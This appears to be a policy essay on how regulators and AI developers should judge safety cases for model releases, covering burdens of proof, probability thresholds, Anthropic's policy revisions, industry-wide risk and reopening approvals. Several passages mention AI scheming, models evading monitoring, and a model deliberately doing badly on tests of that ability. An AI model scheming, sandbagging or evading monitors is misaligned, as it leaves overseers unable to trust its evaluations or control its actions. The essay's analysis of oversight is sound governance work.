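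The directive shifted the burden of persuasion to Anthropic on 12 June. The government had previously needed grounds to stop the company from selling the models, but now Anthropic had to satisfy the government before it could sell them, and nobody had published what that would require. The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because the department had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

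A poor process can still produce a reasonable decision. If leaving a dangerous model online for three weeks would be nine times as bad as needlessly withdrawing a safe one, withdrawal makes sense above a 10% chance of danger. A credible jailbreak might be enough to pass that threshold. The government could have made this argument publicly without describing the jailbreak, and then other developers would have known what to expect.

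They had to guess instead. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after what had happened to Anthropic. Conner wrote that article too, and the think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports the main point that, in practice, OpenAI had to wait for approval. Licensing would at least normally come with a published test, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal, and the article argues that Congress should provide disclosure and judicial review.

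### Auditors under the White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord six companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

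The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. The standards are internal, so a company could set itself an easy one and pass. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and a release doesn't have to wait for one. The companies have accepted a burden of production, because they will pay somebody to gather evidence, but not a burden of persuasion. A company could fix much of this by promising not to release a model until its auditor has reported on a stated safety claim.

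### A check for a release case

A reviewer can take these questions in order. If the developer can't answer one, the release should wait.

1. What is the developer releasing, to whom, and with which tools? A case for a service doesn't cover the weights.
2. What is the safety claim, and does it limit the harm to people who don't use the model?
3. How bad are wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, counting everybody's losses? What required probability follows, and did someone write it down before the results came in?
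4. Did testers attack the version that will go out, with the tools users will have? For weights, did they also remove the safeguards and retrain the model on a realistic attacker's budget?
5. What margin allows for abilities that testers missed and for improvements after release? How wrong were the developer's earlier estimates?
6. If the developer argues that the model adds little risk, is it comparing like with like? For weights, the comparison is with models that people can already download.
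7. Which outsiders tested the model, what did the developer refuse to show them, and did they finish before the decision?
8. For a service, how fast can the developer notice misuse and cut off one user or all of them? When did it last practise?
9. For weights, what did the developer learn from running the model as a service, and which finding would have stopped publication?
10. What is the best argument against release, who made it, and how likely is the safety claim to be true once the reviewer has taken it into account?

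The reviewer should approve the release only if the answer to the last question is at least the required probability from question 3. If the reviewer can't give that answer as a number, the developer hasn't met the standard.

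## When the safety case falls short or later fails

A reviewer who can't approve a request as it stands may still be able to approve a smaller request, or the same one later. Suppose wrongly releasing a model would do 99 units of harm and wrongly refusing it would do 1. Approval then requires the safety claim to be at least 99% likely to be true, but the reviewer thinks it is only 96% likely. The table uses invented figures to show what the developer could do about the gap.

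| Choice | Cost of wrongful approval | Cost of wrongful refusal | Required probability | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 99 | 1 | 99% | 96% |
| Vetted customers only | 12 | 0.6 | 95.2% | 96% |
| Full release with an extra filter | 9.9 | 0.8 | 92.5% | 96% |
| Full release after more tests, all clean | 99 | 1 | 99% | 99.2% |

Narrowing the use is quick and lets the developer learn from real customers. But the developer may add customers a few at a time until the narrow release becomes a full release that nobody approved.

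An extra filter keeps more of the benefit. In the table, it blocks nine-tenths of the harm and a fifth of the useful work. But the developer has to show that the filter works that well, and has probably had less time to test it than to test the model.

More testing raises the probability that the model is safe without changing the standard of proof. The 99.2% figure assumes that the tests catch 80% of unsafe models and never flag a safe one. More testing is the best choice when someone can name a test whose result would change the decision.

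Delaying a release without testing makes sense only if the same release will do less harm later, for instance because software makers are fixing flaws that the model could exploit. Somebody should write down what has to happen before the delay ends, or it will end when people get impatient.

The developer can also proceed with the release and admit the shortfall. At 96% confidence, the expected harm is 3.96 units from approving the full release and 0.96 from refusing it, so approval is the worse choice unless refusal is about four times as harmful as the reviewer assumed. It might be, for example, if only this model can stop an attack already under way. Admitting the shortfall openly at least keeps the standard in place for the next model. The admission should give the size of the gap, the name of whoever accepted it, and the date the permission expires.

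### How to recognise a lowered standard

A developer can also close the gap by changing the standard. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy, so outsiders can check for such changes. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that those protections had to stop. It reasoned that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting past its filters than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. In July 2026, it clarified that a model has not crossed its threshold for automated AI research if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI.

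Both changes came with a stated reason and made the policy easier to satisfy. The timing of the first is suspicious but doesn't prove a motive. A fairer test would be to assess the new model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the old wording would have blocked the model and the new wording doesn't, the standard has fallen, whatever the reason for the change.

Unexplained changes deserve more suspicion. Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its policy in February 2026 without saying why. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wonders whether the company's models would now pass every test for them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for GovAI, suggest that Anthropic may have stopped expecting a catastrophe from them. They add that cyberattacks were never a formal category in the old policy, only an ability the company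 was assessing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

A claim can also get weaker while its percentage stays the same. For example, "99% sure that the model won't cause a catastrophe" can become "99% sure that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely than its rivals do", and people who remember only the number won't notice.

### The argument from competition

The usual reason for going ahead despite a shortfall is that rivals will go ahead anyway. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that companies would have less than a 20% chance of making a high-standard safety case if AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work arrived within four years. Such a case would have to limit a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe to about 0.25%.

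To make the safety case, companies would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable governments. Greenblatt thought no company would manage this in time without crippling its own work. They would also have to rule out scheming. Even with very favourable evidence, he could imagine getting the chance of scheming down only to about 3%. Lowering it to 0.25% would take further evidence about 12 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one.

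He didn't expect any company to stop on its own, because the pause would last for years and the company would lose its place at the frontier. He also didn't think a notably careful company should stop, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from other companies' models. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are consistent with his prediction, since the company stopped only some of its work for a few weeks.

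Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies on a similar argument. The company had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew that promise, arguing that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

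Anthropic could also have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund give a further reason for the change. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could force an expensive pause, so the company had an incentive not to reach that finding.

Even under the old policy, a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund point out that strong safeguards were the default then, whereas Anthropic now starts from weaker ones and needs a reason to strengthen them. When nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the new policy therefore doesn't require the strong safeguards that the old one would have kept.

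### Five developers at 1% each

Suppose five developers each run a separate 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Each developer can truthfully say that its own share is small, because if it stopped, the total would still be 3.9%. If a government decided the public should bear at most 2%, all five might point out that their own 1% is below the limit. To keep the total under 2%, each would have to stay under about 0.4%. Greenblatt suggested treating 0.25% as a budget for the whole industry, which would leave each of the five about 0.05%.

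Competition makes each developer's share of the risk look even smaller. If one developer stopped and its customers moved to the other four, the risk from each of those might rise to 1.2%. The total would then be 4.7%, so stopping would have achieved almost nothing. All five can correctly make this argument at once, even though the risk would vanish if they all stopped.

Anthropic goes further and argues that a careful developer's withdrawal could make the world less safe. In this example, that would happen if the risk from each of the other developers rose above about 1.25%. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore have to show why its absence would make its rivals at least a quarter more dangerous. It might point to safety research that its rivals copy. It would also have to explain why it is the careful one, since the other four will probably say the same about themselves.

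The new policy requires some of this. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is lower, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how much that comparison affected the decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the two executives who normally decide.

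Regulators could use these disclosures to add up the shares. But each report would still cover only one developer's decision, and no board has the job of refusing when the total is too high.

### A promise to delay, if clearly ahead

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The promise applies when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold up development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

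Because the promise to delay requires "clear evidence", it doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure how close its rivals are. Anthropic will often be unsure, since companies hide their best work. A promise to delay unless a rival was clearly close would have required Anthropic to delay in those cases.

There is a similar promise for the case where every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic would then match their precautions and delay if it had to. Mowshowitz thinks the likeliest situation is a close rival with worse precautions, and neither promise covers that. (The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases.)

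His main complaint is that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. A company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that it is. He also objects that nothing in the policy has to happen before a release. This is mostly right, since the regular Risk Reports don't coincide with releases and neither outside reviewers nor the Trust normally has to approve a release.

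Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later accepted it. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise the company would break when it mattered. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

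Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but it gives up some of the pressure that a promise puts on a company. Breaking a promise is embarrassing, even if the company was probably going to break it. A company that openly calls the risk unacceptable and then approves the model may face much less criticism.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says the company raced to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include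 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is unfair. The signatures are also little guide to how dangerous its models are, since most of the signers can't have seen the evidence. But the sale raised more than $81 billion, which gives Anthropic a large financial incentive to keep going, and that is a good argument for letting somebody else judge whether its safety case is strong enough.

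### Limits that every developer shares

An agreement among competitors ought to weaken competition as a reason for going ahead. In September 2026, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but the developer would bear the burden of persuasion, since going past each limit "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

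Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for an opening offer, but companies will find the missing parts hardest to agree on.

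OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the *pretraining loss*, so both measures carry the same information, and lower is better for both.

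Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit, including that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

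Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily stay under the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. And if the limit covered only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

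The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan's figures are a convincing reason not to use loss alone. His extra measures have a weakness, since a model might deliberately do badly on tests of its ability to evade monitoring. Neither company has said how sure anyone must be that the safeguards are sufficient.

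Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such a rule would hold. He considers a version in which a company must halt until it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so he expects the auditors to make unprincipled judgements under great pressure to say yes. He expects companies would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. He also thinks the rule would take effect too late and would not cover other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research methods.

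Taken literally, the rule would ban such models for now, but he predicts that people would lower the standard instead. Fixing a number before the audit and publishing it with the auditors' own estimate would make such a change easier to see, but wouldn't prevent it.

### When to reopen an approval

A safety case can also fail after a reviewer has accepted it. Suppose the developer in the opening example ran its extra tests, reached 99.2% confidence in its safety claim, and released the model. Three months later, the model helps somebody in a way that the safety case had ruled out. The reviewer judges that such an incident is five times as likely if the safety claim is false as it is if the claim is true. The odds that the claim is true therefore fall from 124 to 1 to about 25 to 1, or 96%, which is too low for the reviewer to have approved the release.

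Other evidence can do the same. A monitor may miss more than its developer thought, or outsiders may find a way to remove the safeguards. The developer may retrain the model or give it new tools. Someone may develop a better test or find a flaw in an old one.

A workable rule is to reopen a safety case only when new evidence, taken at face value, would push the probability that its safety claim is true below the standard of proof. The critic or the monitoring team has to produce that evidence. Once the case is reopened, the developer has to persuade the reviewer again, as it did before release.

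Whether the model stays on sale depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator instead had to show that the claim was more likely false than true, it would need evidence 124 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, and the incident falls far short of that. If it had to be 99% sure that the claim was false, it would need evidence about 12,000 times as likely. Until the regulator had that evidence, the model would stay on sale, even though nobody would have approved it had they known about the incident.

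Withdrawing a model causes losses that refusing to release it doesn't, because people have come to rely on the model. If these double the loss from stopping a safe model, from 1 to 2, the required probability of safety falls from 99% to 98%. That reduction is fair, but 96% is still too low. The developer should restrict the model while it gathers new evidence, and a partial restriction may be enough if the problem affects only one use.

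Anthropic's policy requires a new analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. In its Risk Reports, the company must also consider whether some earlier decisions about internal use still look reasonable in light of new information. These provisions require the company to report, but not to restrict the model in the meantime.

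### Makena

The drug Makena shows what can happen when a regulator has to do the work of reversing an approval. Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In February 2011, the FDA gave it accelerated approval, which lets a drug go on sale based on an indirect sign of benefit, on the condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The company still had to show that the babies were healthier.

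The follow-up trial, which had about 1,700 women and reported in 2019, found no benefit from the drug. The rate of births before 35 weeks was 11.0% with the drug and 11.5% without it. Serious complications or death affected 5.6% of the babies whose mothers took the drug and 5.0% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Makena stayed on sale for another four years. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, and its owner asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The company argued that most women in the follow-up trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the original trial, so the drug might still help women at high risk. This was a reasonable doubt, but nobody had shown that the drug helped those women. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the agency ordered it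 in April 2023.

The law allowed the FDA to withdraw Makena without proving it useless, because the larger follow-up trial had failed to confirm the drug's benefit. But the agency had to open the case, hold the hearing and reach a final decision before sales stopped, so delay favoured the company. Meanwhile, women kept having weekly injections that carried a risk of side effects such as blood clots, without a confirmed benefit.

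A four-year delay would be far worse for AI, since four years covers the whole period since ChatGPT's release. Approval for an AI model could instead expire on a fixed date, perhaps six months after release, unless the developer had shown by then that the safety claim still met the standard. If the evidence was late or unclear, the developer would have to restrict the model until the question was settled. This works for a model offered as a service, but developers can't restrict weights that people have already downloaded, so all the evidence for downloadable models has to come before release.
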